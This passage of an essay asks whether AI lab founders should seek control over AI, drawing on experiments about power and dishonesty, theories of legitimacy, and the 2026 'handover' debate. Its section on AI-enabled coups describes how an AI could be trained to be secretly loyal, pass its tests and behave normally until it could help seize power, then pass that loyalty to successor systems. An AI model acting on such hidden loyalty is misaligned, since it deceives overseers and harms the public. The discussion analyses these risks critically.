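Someone who claims 20 correct guesses therefore has an estimated cheat rate of 40 per cent. Students who ranked public administration among their top two careers cheated 36 per cent of the time on average, compared with 46 per cent for the others.

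Money explains part of the difference between Denmark and India. Danish public servants earn less than they could in private firms, and the students who cared most about pay were less honest and less interested in public service. When Barfort and colleagues asked students to choose between jobs at hypothetical salaries, more of the dishonest students chose public service when it paid more. In India, a government post can offer opportunities for graft that a private job does not.

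Olsen, Hjorth and colleagues ran dice games with 1,091 prospective public employees in ten countries and found more cheating in the more corrupt countries (*Behavioral Dishonesty in the Public Sector*). But corruption does not always drive honest people away from government. Gans-Morse and colleagues (2021) found that Russian students who wanted to work in government cheated less than their classmates, even though corruption is common in Russia.

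In these studies, who applies for a position of authority seems to depend on what the job offers, which undermines the idea that such positions always attract the worst people. A frontier lab in 2026 offers its leader both enormous wealth and a chance to protect humanity, so it could attract people drawn by either. Motives are also a weak guide to how honest any one person is, because the 10-point gap in cheating between the two groups of Danish students is only about a quarter of the standard deviation among students generally.

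Wanting a government job is also very different from wanting power, and most of the students in Bangalore and Copenhagen were only choosing a career. *Selection effects on dishonest behavior* (2021) is closer to the worry about founders because it let some participants choose a version of a game that allowed cheating. They cheated more than people who had to play that version. Charging a fee for it put some people off, but those who paid cheated more. If the same is true of AI, making it harder to found a lab would reduce the number of founders without necessarily improving them.

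### Choosing leaders partly by lot

Choosing leaders partly by lot can weaken the link between wanting power and getting it. The Venetian Republic chose its doges by alternating lotteries and votes from 1268 until 1797, which made it hard for any family to arrange the result.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *How to prevent leadership hubris?*, Berger, Osterloh and colleagues (2020) compared leaders who had won a competition with leaders chosen by lot, either from everyone or from a shortlist of strong performers. Overconfident people who had won outright claimed more for themselves than overconfident people chosen by lot from the shortlist. A winner can tell herself that she earned her position, which is harder for someone who knows that the draw could easily have picked another qualified person.

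A lottery may sometimes pass over the best candidate, but little is lost if the shortlist is good. Suppose three candidates to run a lab would give humanity an 80, 79 and 78 per cent chance of a good outcome. A random draw gives an average chance of 79 per cent, one percentage point less than always picking the best candidate, and nobody can measure candidates that accurately. The lottery is worthwhile if it makes the chosen leader even slightly more willing to listen to others.

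But somebody has to draw up the shortlist and hold the draw. A board could do this when it replaces a chief executive, whereas a founder appoints herself. According to the argument for taking charge, she should do so precisely because she trusts her own judgement more than other people's. Choosing a leader by lot also does nothing to limit what that person can do with the job.

### What people believe about their own virtue

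In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority* (2017), Tappin and McKay asked 270 people to rate themselves and the average person on traits related to morality, sociability and competence. Rating oneself above average can be reasonable, since some people are better than average and everyone knows more about their own conduct than about a stranger's. Tappin and McKay therefore estimated how much of each person's claimed advantage could be justified. Nearly everyone claimed more moral superiority than that, and the excess was larger for morality than for the other traits.

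A single study of 270 people would not prove much, but people's tendency to rate themselves above average is one of the best-supported findings in social psychology. Zell and colleagues (2020) combined research on more than 950,000 people and found the tendency consistently, and more strongly for personality than for ability.

Research on self-assessment matters most to someone considering whether to lead a lab when she estimates how much better she would do than whoever would be in control instead. She is likely to overrate her own integrity, just as her rivals are likely to overrate theirs. The research does not show how much she should lower her estimate, because nobody has compared people's ratings of their own virtue with how they handle AI.

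People also often fail to live up to standards they sincerely hold. In the second Swiss experiment, slightly more than half of the low-power leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option still used it at least once in the last ten rounds. Extra power made this worse. The leaders had said what a responsible leader should do, which is easier than predicting what they would do themselves when money was at stake. Founders who promise to stop, share control or accept dismissal are in a similar position, but will face much larger temptations.

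### From a student to the head of an AI company

The leaders in the second Swiss experiment earned about $59 each, while the head of a frontier lab may control billions. But larger rewards had little effect on simple lies in a review by Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, cited by Olsen and colleagues, of 72 studies with 32,000 people in 43 countries. People lied about as much when the reward rose 500-fold, from a few cents to $50. Still, $50 is trivial beside a share in OpenAI, and the Swiss leaders took more when selfishness paid three times as well.

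The experiments could overstate the danger of power, because the Swiss leaders acted anonymously, faced no punishment and had no reputation to protect, whereas journalists, courts and employees watch a chief executive. The experiments could also understate the danger, because the students had power for less than a day and could not change the rules. A chief executive can spend years choosing her advisers and weakening the people meant to restrain her, and OpenAI's directors learned in 2023 that a formal check may do little. The experiments also can't show how someone changes after a decade of deference from others.

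The students were mostly about 21, but the results for the Indian nurses and politicians, who were working adults, point in the same direction. A more serious limitation is that almost all these studies measure whether people lie or take money for themselves. A founder who thinks she is saving humanity faces a different temptation, to overrule other people for their own good. She might never cheat at dice but still ignore her board because she is certain the board is wrong, and none of these experiments tests for that.

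### Popular claims that go too far

The Stanford prison experiment of 1971 is the best-known study cited to show that power corrupts, but it is poor evidence of what power does by itself. Students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners, and many people concluded that ordinary people become cruel as soon as they have power. In 2019 Thibault Le Texier reported from the experiment's archives that the organisers had told the guards how to treat the prisoners.

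Claims about hormones also deserve caution. In the second Swiss experiment, extra power affected leaders with high testosterone more than twice as strongly as those with low testosterone, but it affected both groups. One result from 168 young leaders does not justify using saliva tests to screen chief executives. The claim that standing in an expansive "power pose" raises testosterone and makes people take more risks became famous after a study of 42 people. Ranehill and colleagues (2015) repeated the study with 200 people and found that the pose made them feel more powerful but did not change their hormones or behaviour.

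*Powerlessness Also Corrupts* reports that having less power makes people lie more to promote themselves. The founder of a struggling lab has reason to exaggerate to investors and recruits, so keeping a lab small does not guarantee that its leader will be honest.

Plato's claim that the least eager people make the best rulers remains largely untested. The Swiss leaders are a partial test, because they were appointed at random and none had campaigned for the job. Four in five of those who gained power still broke the rule they had endorsed, so a founder who never wanted to be in charge may not be protected by her reluctance from doing the same.

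## The right to decide for others, and the risk if one careful person wins

Suppose a founder understands AI better than her rivals do, judges herself accurately, and will not be corrupted by power. She may still have no right to take control, because someone can decide well without being entitled to decide for other people. Even if everyone granted her that right, it could be dangerous for one person to control AI, however good she is.

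### Being right and being in charge

Legitimacy is the right to make decisions that bind others, and Amodei does not claim that anyone gave it to him. When Anderson Cooper asked in a November 2025 television interview who had elected him and Altman, Amodei answered that nobody had, HotNews' *Șeful unei companii de top din Silicon Valley* reports. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* quotes him as saying he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people were making decisions about AI.

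In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing better than others does not give someone the right to rule them, and he calls the belief that it does the expert/boss fallacy. He accepts that some political decisions are better than others, and that some people are better at recognising them. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks. A doctor may know that her neighbour ought to stop smoking, but she has no right to confiscate his cigarettes. The same objection applies to a founder who says she knows better than the people who did not elect her.

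Estlund argues that authority over people needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept. Even if one person is wiser than everyone else, reasonable people will disagree about who that is, as Amodei's admirers would with Altman's. Estlund thinks democracy can meet this standard because it tends to make better decisions than chance would, and nobody has to agree that some particular person is wiser. Much depends on which points of view count as reasonable. A founder could say that people who dismiss the danger of AI don't qualify, but many of her opponents take the danger as seriously as she does.

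Jason Brennan, who defends rule by the well informed in *Against Democracy* (2016), agrees that knowledge alone gives nobody authority. But he argues that people can lose authority through incompetence, because the ignorant or careless have no right to impose high-stakes decisions on everyone else. If he is right, a careless electorate has a weaker claim to decide about AI than Estlund thinks, but that does not give a founder the authority to decide instead.

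The political scientist Robert Dahl considered a similar question about nuclear weapons in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). He observed that a small group of officials and specialists already made the important decisions, because the subject seemed too complex for ordinary citizens. He called rule by a qualified few guardianship, and traced the idea to Plato. Guardians would have to know which ends are right, want to pursue them, and know how to achieve them. Dahl argued that nuclear specialists had no special claim to moral knowledge. Knowing the range of a missile does not help anyone decide whether it is right to threaten millions of civilians to deter an attack. Even the specialists' technical knowledge was limited where it mattered most, because nobody had ever fought a war between two nuclear powers.

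Dahl was willing to let experts make decisions on other people's behalf, but he objected to giving them the final say. A patient, for example, can let a surgeon operate and still be the one who decides whether to have the operation.

His argument applies closely to AI. The choice might be between building superintelligence now, with a 5 per cent risk of extinction and cures for most diseases within ten years, and waiting twenty years, with a 1 per cent risk. An expert might be able to estimate these numbers, though experts on AI disagree wildly about them. But she could not determine from her expertise how much risk a cure is worth. A healthy 20-year-old and a dying 60-year-old could accept the same figures and prefer different options without either making a technical mistake.

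### The taxi driver who asks

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares the head of an AI company to a taxi driver. The driver is taking a passenger and two family members towards a bridge that has begun to lift for a ship. He asks the passenger whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car, and the passenger declines.

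Häggström then considers Altman's decision about whether to release GPT-5. Unlike in the driver's case, nobody knew the probability of disaster, and eight billion people's lives were at stake rather than four people's. The driver also asks his passengers first, while Altman had asked few or none of the people whose lives he might be risking. Häggström concludes that Altman had an even greater duty of restraint than the driver.

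OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on Häggström's paper. The world's survival does not show that the release was justified, just as a successful jump would not show that the driver was right to try it. A better objection is that AI offers far more than five minutes. Someone who believes that it will cure cancer might instead picture the driver rushing a dying passenger to hospital. That could justify taking a larger risk, but the driver would still have reason to ask any passengers who are conscious.

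The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction that a person would accept in return for continued AI development. He put his own at 2 per cent. Häggström says only that his is well below the present risk, which he judges to be in double digits. He also warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 per cent risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be about 49 per cent (0.98^35).

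Unlike Aaronson, who can choose a Faust parameter for himself, a founder who acts on hers chooses one for everybody. The Manhattan Project is a precedent. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, its physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, and they were right. But in a report dated the following year, three of them still called further work on the problem "highly desirable". The people in charge had gone ahead with the test without asking anyone outside the secret project.

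### Emergencies, votes and governments

People sometimes have authority that nobody voted for. Estlund gives an example that a founder could use. After a plane crash, a flight attendant orders a passenger to help with the injured, and he refuses to recognise her authority. Estlund argues that because the passenger is wrong to refuse, she has authority over him as if he had agreed. Estlund calls this normative consent.

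Everyone on the plane can see the wreckage, the flight attendant's orders concern bandages and stretchers, and the attendant's authority ends when the ambulances arrive. A founder who expects extinction within a few years might see herself in the same role, but people disagree about whether AI is an emergency at all, her decisions would affect almost everything, and her authority would have no end date. She is also helping to build the technology she fears could cause the extinction. The Roman Republic let a dictator take emergency powers, but an official had to appoint him, and his term was limited to six months. By analogy, an emergency might entitle someone to shut down an AI system that was escaping its owners' control, which is a much narrower power than commanding a superintelligence.

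Asking everyone's permission also looks impossible. In medicine, patients can refuse treatment by withholding informed consent, but Häggström accepts that this doesn't work for technologies that affect whole societies. Technological progress would stop if each of eight billion people had a veto. Without a veto, some would have to live with a risk they had refused, which the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson says should not be called informed consent. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. He wrote in 2025 that nothing like this existed. He also cites polls suggesting that a silent majority, at least in the West, favors slowing down.

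The founder can reply that she is only running a lawful business, and that nobody held a referendum on the car or the smartphone. This is a good defence of starting a lab and selling a chatbot to people who want one. It weakens as the company gains power over people who never dealt with it, because nobody can opt out of extinction or a world government the way a customer can switch phones.

Delay also harms people who did not agree to it, such as someone who dies of a disease that AI would have cured a year later. Those deaths are an argument for going faster, but voters could weigh them against the risk of speed, so they don't give a founder the right to decide alone.

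Her best reply may be that no government has an undisputed right to decide for everyone either. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, so an American election would leave out the other 96 per cent. China's citizens can't vote their government out. After the American government clashed with Anthropic over two of the company's models, Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) concluded that Washington now had the power and the will to stop a frontier model from spreading, but did not yet have a clear answer to who should make that decision, what evidence should trigger it, or how the public would know that it was justified. Amodei told CBS in September that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could.

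These are good reasons not to hand a superintelligence to whichever president is in office, but some rulers are more legitimate than others. Voters can remove an American government and courts can overrule it, while a founder with complete control of AI would answer to nobody. A founder who takes the objection seriously could refuse to give a bad government command of the system and also give up her own claim to it.

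### Why other people resist

Even a founder with excellent motives should expect opposition. In 2024 Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, explained why in three claims about people who work on AI safety.

Ngo first claimed that they are structurally power-seeking, meaning that they tend to act in ways that significantly increase their own power. They raise a lot of money, seek influence in governments and companies, recruit students, try to shape the values of AI systems, and argue for keeping some research and models from the public. He thought they do this more than most advocacy groups because they judge actions by their results, believe that time is short, and focus on a small elite. He did not mean that they are selfish, or even that they are wrong to do these things, since nobody achieves much without some power.

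Ngo's second claim was that others resist people who gather power, whatever their reasons. Outsiders can rarely tell good motives from bad ones, and they have learned that an argument for giving somebody power is often an excuse invented afterwards. So they look at who would gain power, and oppose them. Ngo's examples included anger at labs that withhold their models, suspicion of billionaire donors, and the rise of a movement that wants faster, open development.

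His third claim was that such strategies will become riskier as AI becomes more important, because the rewards of controlling AI will grow and attract people who are much better at winning power struggles. A researcher who starts a contest for control because she understands AI may lose it to a general or a politician.

Some people in the field objected that Ngo had lumped together groups that barely cooperate and sometimes work against each other. He answered that outsiders see little difference between them, as an atheist does between Baptists and Episcopalians. Another reader proposed getting better at winning power struggles. That might help the founder, but if other factions do the same, the struggle only gets fiercer.

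The charge Ngo predicted was easy to find in 2026. An American newsletter writer argued that the real fight was over who would control AI, and that "AI Doomers" wanted to capture it for their own circle. The writer described one camp of activists who want to halt AI but would settle for a few approved, closely supervised developers, and another of companies such as Anthropic, which warn of catastrophe and offer themselves as the careful managers. The writer claimed that auditors and safety rules would make outsiders permanent gatekeepers and crush smaller competitors.

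Much of this is unfair. Most people who campaign to stop the labs, including Anthropic, are not asking to run one, and an auditor who can block a dangerous model has far less power than the company that builds it. But the writer also said that most of the people under attack were sincere. That is Ngo's point, because believing the founder was sincere did not make her power more acceptable.

Resistance of this kind is useful to society because it works even when nobody can tell whether a founder is as good as she claims. But it lowers the founder's chance of gaining control, because critics can deny her money, recruits and political support. Ngo recommended doing more to inform the public and to prevent any group from gaining too much power. He also warned people against believing that it is their job to ensure everything goes well, an idea close to Yudkowsky's heroic responsibility. Someone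 who believes this will try to control other people in case they spoil the plan. When they resist, she will worry more and seek still more control.

### Ruling without anyone's help

Rulers have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out policies, and any of these people can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow to reverse Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. An elite unit refused to storm the parliament building where the hardliners' opponents had gathered, and the coup collapsed within three days.

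In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove a safeguard against coups by doing the work of people who might refuse to take part. As an invented example, suppose a plot needs 500 people, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that all 500 keep quiet is less than 1 per cent. If AI systems replace all but ten of them, the chance that those ten keep quiet is about 90 per cent.

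Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. The head of a company or a state could replace staff and soldiers with AI systems that obey that person and not the law. Someone inside a lab could train a system to be secretly loyal to them, so that it passed its tests and behaved normally until it had a chance to help them. Since AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, one generation could pass this loyalty on to the next. A small group could also keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons while everyone else relied on weaker ones.

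This argument concerns future systems, and some steps may prove harder than others because software can replace a programmer more easily than it can replace a soldier on a street corner. But a coup does not require a whole army, and some have succeeded with a few battalions because the rest of the army stayed in its barracks.

If a careful founder builds a system that obeys its owner without question, her good character protects the world only while she controls the system and remains the same person. The system will also obey whoever takes her place. A colleague could give it a secret loyalty, a government could seize it, or a foreign spy could steal it. Eventually she will die or retire, and somebody will succeed her.

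### Values that never change

Power that needs nobody's cooperation could also last much longer than any regime in history. So far, even the most rigid governments have changed because rulers died, heirs disagreed with them, subjects rebelled or neighbours invaded. In a 2022 report on AGI and lock-in, Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could let a regime avoid all of these. A ruler could record a detailed description of her values, store many copies and correct any errors in them. She could then build institutions out of AI systems that pursue those values and never age. They conclude that these institutions could probably last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if no outside power disrupted them.

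The argument is about what would be technically possible, not what is likely, and it assumes that people can make AI do what they intend. But a large improvement in stability would still matter. A regime with a 2 per cent chance of falling each year lasts 50 years on average. If AI made it a thousand times less likely to fall each year, it would last 50,000 years on average.

Permanence is a problem even if the ruler is kind. Aristotle thought harder about ethics than almost anyone of his time, yet he defended slavery. If a well-meaning Athenian had made his city's values permanent, nobody could have corrected that mistake. The founder presumably has moral blind spots too, and by definition she doesn't know what they are.

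She could try to avoid this by making only a few things permanent, such as a ban on slavery and a guarantee that people may keep debating everything else. That would be much better than imposing a complete set of values, but she would still have to decide who takes part in the debate, what counts as a fair result and whether her AI systems must obey it. As long as she can overrule the result, the guarantee depends on her keeping her word, and she can change that only by giving up her control.

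### One ring, three rings or many

Because of these dangers, the writer who likened a single AGI project to Tolkien's Ring worried even about a benevolent one. The writer argued that a project powerful enough to take over the world wrongs everyone else, even if they end up happy, because it abruptly takes away their power to object. But it is fair to persuade people to share one's values, or to earn money by selling them something. A large coalition of countries would be better than one company, but it would still need their citizens' approval, which would be hard to get if AI were advancing quickly.

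The comparison draws on an idea of freedom that the philosopher Philip Pettit has defended. A slave with a kind master is not free, because the master could become unkind at any moment and nothing would stop him. Everyone would be in that position under a benevolent founder with an unbeatable AI.

The writer also thought that the Ring would be hard to use well. Companies have to pay attention to what people want because customers can go elsewhere, but a single controller would not have to. The holder would also always have a reason to postpone sharing power, because keeping it leaves all her options open. Altman's plan to solve the technical problem first and share superintelligence afterwards has this difficulty.

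Three AI projects might be safer than one. If several projects competed to sell AI to the rest of the world, their customers would become more capable and harder to exploit. Customers could demand proof that the systems had no secret loyalty to their makers, and if one project behaved badly, the others could punish it. OpenAI argued similarly in November 2026 that competition is a way to prevent a concentration of power. But three projects could also collude, and competition brings back the race that makes each less careful.

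Some people find a single controller much less alarming. In an online debate about AI safety, one participant argued that the owner of an obedient superintelligence could be kind with almost no sacrifice. She could tell it to improve everyone's lives and choose among its suggestions, so she would need to be only slightly more kind than cruel. The participant strongly distrusted Altman, but guessed that even he would probably bring about a very good future as "god-emperor for eternity".

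Everyone else could still be richer than today if one person owned superintelligence. If it made the world economy a thousand times larger and its owner kept 99 per cent, the remaining 1 per cent would be ten times the size of today's whole economy. Other participants pointed out that dictators have often been brutal because they feared rivals. An owner whom nobody could overthrow would have less to fear, so cruelty would no longer be useful to her.

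She would not need anyone's work or consent, so kindness would no longer be useful to her either. Small kindnesses also depend on what the ruler thinks is good for people. A slightly benevolent ruler with firm religious or political beliefs might try to change everyone else's, thinking it would help them. The participant who made the argument also conceded that a sadistic owner could create something worse than extinction, and was not comfortable with the gamble. Sadists may be rare among the public, but they may be more common among people who win struggles for absolute power.

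The other argument for a single controller is that the alternatives would not last. If a hundred people each owned an AI that could cause a catastrophe, and each had a 1 per cent chance of causing one in a given year, the chance of at least one that year would be 63 per cent. With a single, equally fallible owner, it would be 1 per cent. Mowshowitz's objection to Altman also applies here, because owners who let their AI act freely would outcompete those who supervised it closely. On this view, widely shared control tends to end in either disaster or rule by machines, unless one project wins first.

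The calculation assumes that any owner could harm everyone and that nobody could stop her. If the other 99 owners could detect and block an attack, dispersed control might be safer than a single owner whom nobody could stop. No one yet knows whether advanced AI will be better at attack or defence. There are also many options between one owner and a hundred. Several states already share control of dangerous technologies through treaties and inspections, imperfectly but without a world ruler.

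A founder who compares herself with her rivals therefore has to count the risk of permanent bad rule as well as the risk that AI causes a disaster. Suppose the chance of avoiding a disaster is 80 per cent if she has sole control and 70 per cent if several projects share the lead. Suppose also that, if there is no disaster, sole control leads to permanent bad rule 15 per cent of the time and shared control 5 per cent of the time. The chance of a good outcome is then 68 per cent (0.80 × 0.85) under sole control and 66.5 per cent (0.70 × 0.95) under shared control, so her advantage shrinks from 10 percentage points to 1.5. If sole control leads to permanent bad rule 20 per cent of the time, its chance of a good outcome falls to 64 per cent, which makes it the worse option even though she is better at making AI safe.

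### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In all these cases a human stays in charge, but some people who build AI expect that eventually no human will be. Ruxandra Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (November 2026) describes a conversation with an employee of one of the big labs. He thought that once superintelligence existed, humanity's only option would be to live under the permanent rule of an AI. He said this was not his preferred outcome, but he thought it much better than everyone dying.

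"Handoverism" is critics' name for the belief that people should hand control to AI. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) examines how people can keep control of their institutions as AI becomes more capable. Dean Ball is OpenAI's head of strategic futures, but he published the essay as his own view.

The argument became a public dispute on 25 November, when Madison Mills (2026) reported on views inside Anthropic in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. People familiar with internal discussions told her that some employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. They reason that once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it would be irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare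 this to self-driving cars, which they say people should prefer once statistics show they are safer.

Mills also cited a slide from several years ago, revealed in a lawsuit, that linked Anthropic's vision of a better world with the words "utopia ruled by god in a box". A critic later quoted more of the text, which makes the slide look more like a prompt for discussion because it includes a question about what the vision is and has those words in brackets. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei has often advocated human control and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

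Most of the remarks by Amodei that Mills collected are about particular tasks. Amodei said that people would want to turn over "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI, and that AI systems might one day lead research projects and give instructions to human scientists. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. The remark that comes closest to being about government is in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in humans. But he offered this as one possibility, and added that the rules could come from human values.

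Amodei replied the same day, writing that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, according to Amanda Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. His argument was much like Estlund's. He said that defenders of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubted they were right, but said that even if they were, nobody should sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He thought the same argument applied word for word to government by AI.

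Dario Amodei distinguished governing people from carrying out tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thought letting AI do more of these tasks would often save lives, but he also saw reasons for limits. AI that builds its own successors might improve faster than anyone can control, and some automation might have to slow down to protect jobs. He thought governments, companies, individuals and society at large should each decide some of these cases, rather than one decision-maker settling them all, according to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*.

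Rivals had been taking advantage of the issue. Altman had said earlier in the month that he wanted people to have agency over the future, and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Everyone in the dispute had a commercial interest. Anthropic had gone public the week before, and its shares fell below their initial price on the day Amodei replied.

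Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought that support for a handover was a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and an even more reasonable one from what other Anthropic leaders had said. He cited Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of people in AI safety support a handover, and her view that support is even stronger inside the labs. Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before publishing the essay, so her estimate is hard to rely on. It is also easy to confuse people who want a handover with people who only expect one. Ball made this distinction when he told Mills that the view was extremely common in AI safety circles but that people "don't always think it's good".

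On the published evidence, some people at Anthropic probably favour giving AI a great deal of authority, though Amodei has consistently said in public that he does not want AI to govern. Even so, competition could cause people to lose control without anyone having chosen it.

A founder who deliberately handed power to an AI she had designed would still face the question of legitimacy. Before giving up her power, she would have used it to decide for everyone else what the AI values and when it is ready to rule, and that could be the most important political decision anyone ever makes.

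Amodei's argument also applies to the labs. If security can't justify taking decisions away from the public, the danger of AI can't by itself entitle a company to make them. One critic replied to him that a legitimate democratic process would begin by asking whether to build AGI at all, which no electorate has had a chance to decide. In February Amodei had told Dwarkesh Patel that representative governments might one day have a say in Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the model's values. He said he would not do it yet because legislatures are too slow. This was an argument from efficiency. The constitution is a company's document rather than a country's government, but it will matter more as Claude makes more decisions.

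## Ways to shape AI without controlling it, and ways to bind those who do

Someone who decides she has no right to choose for everyone can still do a lot about AI. Several people who understood the danger as well as any founder have left the labs, done research outside them or campaigned to close them. Their impact is harder to judge than a founder's because they were trying to change other people's decisions.

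### People who chose something else

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, left Google in May 2023. He told the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with the normal excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." Glover's scientist gives almost the same excuse. Hinton wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, and that Google had acted very responsibly. Later that month he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction.

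Hinton later supported SB 1047, the California bill that OpenAI lobbied against, but the governor vetoed it. A Nobel Prize in 2024 gave him a larger audience. He helped make fear of AI respectable, though nobody can trace a particular law to him, and Google kept building AI. Leaving Google was easier for him than it would be for most researchers, because he was famous, near the end of his career and had sold a company to Google ten years earlier.

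Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, stayed in research. He chaired an international scientific report on AI safety for a group of governments, and in June 2025 he launched a nonprofit called LawZero with about $30 million. LawZero is trying to build a system Bengio calls Scientist AI, which would estimate how likely statements are to be true and have no goals of its own. Before an AI agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm, and a safeguard would block the action if the probability was too high.

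Nobody has shown that this method works for very capable agents, and the system would probably have to understand the world about as well as the agent it checks. LawZero's initial funding is also less than a frontier lab spends in a week. But any lab could adopt the method if it works, so Bengio does not have to outcompete other labs to be useful.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) changed course more sharply than either man. Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000, under another name, to build a superintelligence, but soon turned to working out how to make one safe. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it no longer expected this research to succeed in time and would concentrate instead on persuading governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI everywhere. Its researchers have since drafted a treaty. They admit that it would sacrifice some of AI's benefits and America's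 lead, and would create some openings for authoritarian abuse, but they think racing is more dangerous.

No government has agreed to a halt, but Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. MIRI argued for a ban when hardly any politician would have considered one, though frightened employees and the accidents of 2026 may have done more to win sponsors for it.

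One of those employees was Jacob Coxon, who had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". According to the columnists Sharma and Monalisa, he said that neither company was acting responsibly, and current Anthropic researchers publicly agreed with parts of his warning. He said the race was trapping even the more careful companies.

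IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI* reports a friendlier account from Amodei, who said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. He added that Coxon had called Anthropic the most responsible company in the industry. Both accounts may be accurate, since Anthropic could be more responsible than its competitors and still be reckless.

Coxon posted his warning on a Tuesday, and that Saturday Amodei called for a slowdown. The former congressman Adam Kinzinger found the timing convenient, though he did not say that anyone had staged it. In his essay, Amodei gave two other reasons for a slowdown: the attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing role in building its own successors. His plan was also long enough that he may have been preparing it for weeks. Coxon's clearest effect was that interviewers put his words to Amodei on national television,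 and Amodei had to answer them.

### Saunders's principles for people in a race

William Saunders spent three years on OpenAI's safety teams before he resigned in 2024. He used to imagine being a 1940s physicist who had joined the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler. He wanted rules that would have guided him well even if he had been biased, misinformed or manipulated.

Saunders begins by defining racing. Suppose Alice is considering an action that would be bad for everyone else. If she justifies it by saying that it helps her beat Bob, and that the world is better off if she wins, she is racing. This is true even if Bob ignores her. By this definition, anyone at a Western frontier lab who thinks slower progress would be better for the world works for a company that is racing.

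He proposes two principles for decisions that could cause a disaster. The first is to seek the broadest and most legitimate authority that circumstances allow, and at least to involve people who have no money or power at stake. The second is not to impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. He thinks benefits 1.1 times as large as the costs would not be enough, but ten times might be, if independent reviewers agreed and a tenfold error was unlikely. The founder in the earlier example, who expected to make the world 2 percentage points safer while adding 1 point of risk, would fall far short of this standard.

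The other six principles concern racing:

- Write down in advance what would make you stop, and how you would do it.
- Keep checking how close your rivals really are, so that you don't "race your own shadow".
- Weigh the harm of a rival's victory against the danger of racing.
- Make a serious attempt at alternatives, such as negotiating or hiring away a rival's scientists.
- Give no power to people or institutions that nobody can hold to account.
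- Notice when you can no longer live up to your own principles.

Saunders suggests that a company could stop making its models more intelligent without closing its lab, and instead work on making the existing ones reliable. He illustrates accountability with Leo Szilard, who helped persuade President Roosevelt to take the atomic bomb seriously, but this gave him no say over how the project ended. In 1945 Szilard petitioned President Truman to offer Japan terms before using the bomb, but the petition never reached Truman.

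Saunders also describes how employees won a safety commitment from OpenAI. The first draft of its Preparedness Framework did not say whether the company would release a model it had rated a critical danger. When he and several colleagues objected, OpenAI promised not to release such a model unless it could reduce the risk. But the chief executive kept the final say, and many or all of those who objected later left.

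When someone can't uphold these principles, Saunders thinks the safest default is to leave. But each conscientious person who leaves makes it less likely that anyone will object next time. He admits it is hard to know what to do, and that he fears the consequences of acting more than those of not acting. Someone confident that a much worse lab will win can reasonably weigh them differently, but Saunders would want to see her evidence about that lab.

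In 2024, Ngo advised people to make contributions that will succeed if others cooperate, such as a new safety method or a well-drafted law. If others don't cooperate, such work may achieve little, but it usually does little harm either. A plan to shut down every rival lab frightens people because it doesn't need anyone's cooperation.

### Promises and trustees

Some people will lead labs whatever anyone advises, so others have looked for ways to bind them. A promise is more reliable if the person who makes it can't rewrite it or decide when it applies.

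| Device | Who can enforce it | Who can change it | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer project | OpenAI | OpenAI | No |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees, by choosing directors | The trustees and the company, or a large majority of shareholders | Not in a public conflict with the company |
| Claude's instruction to refuse illegitimate seizures of power | Claude, if the training works | Anthropic | Not in a real attempt |
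| Coherent Extrapolated Volition | The AI | Its programmers, until they switch it on | No |
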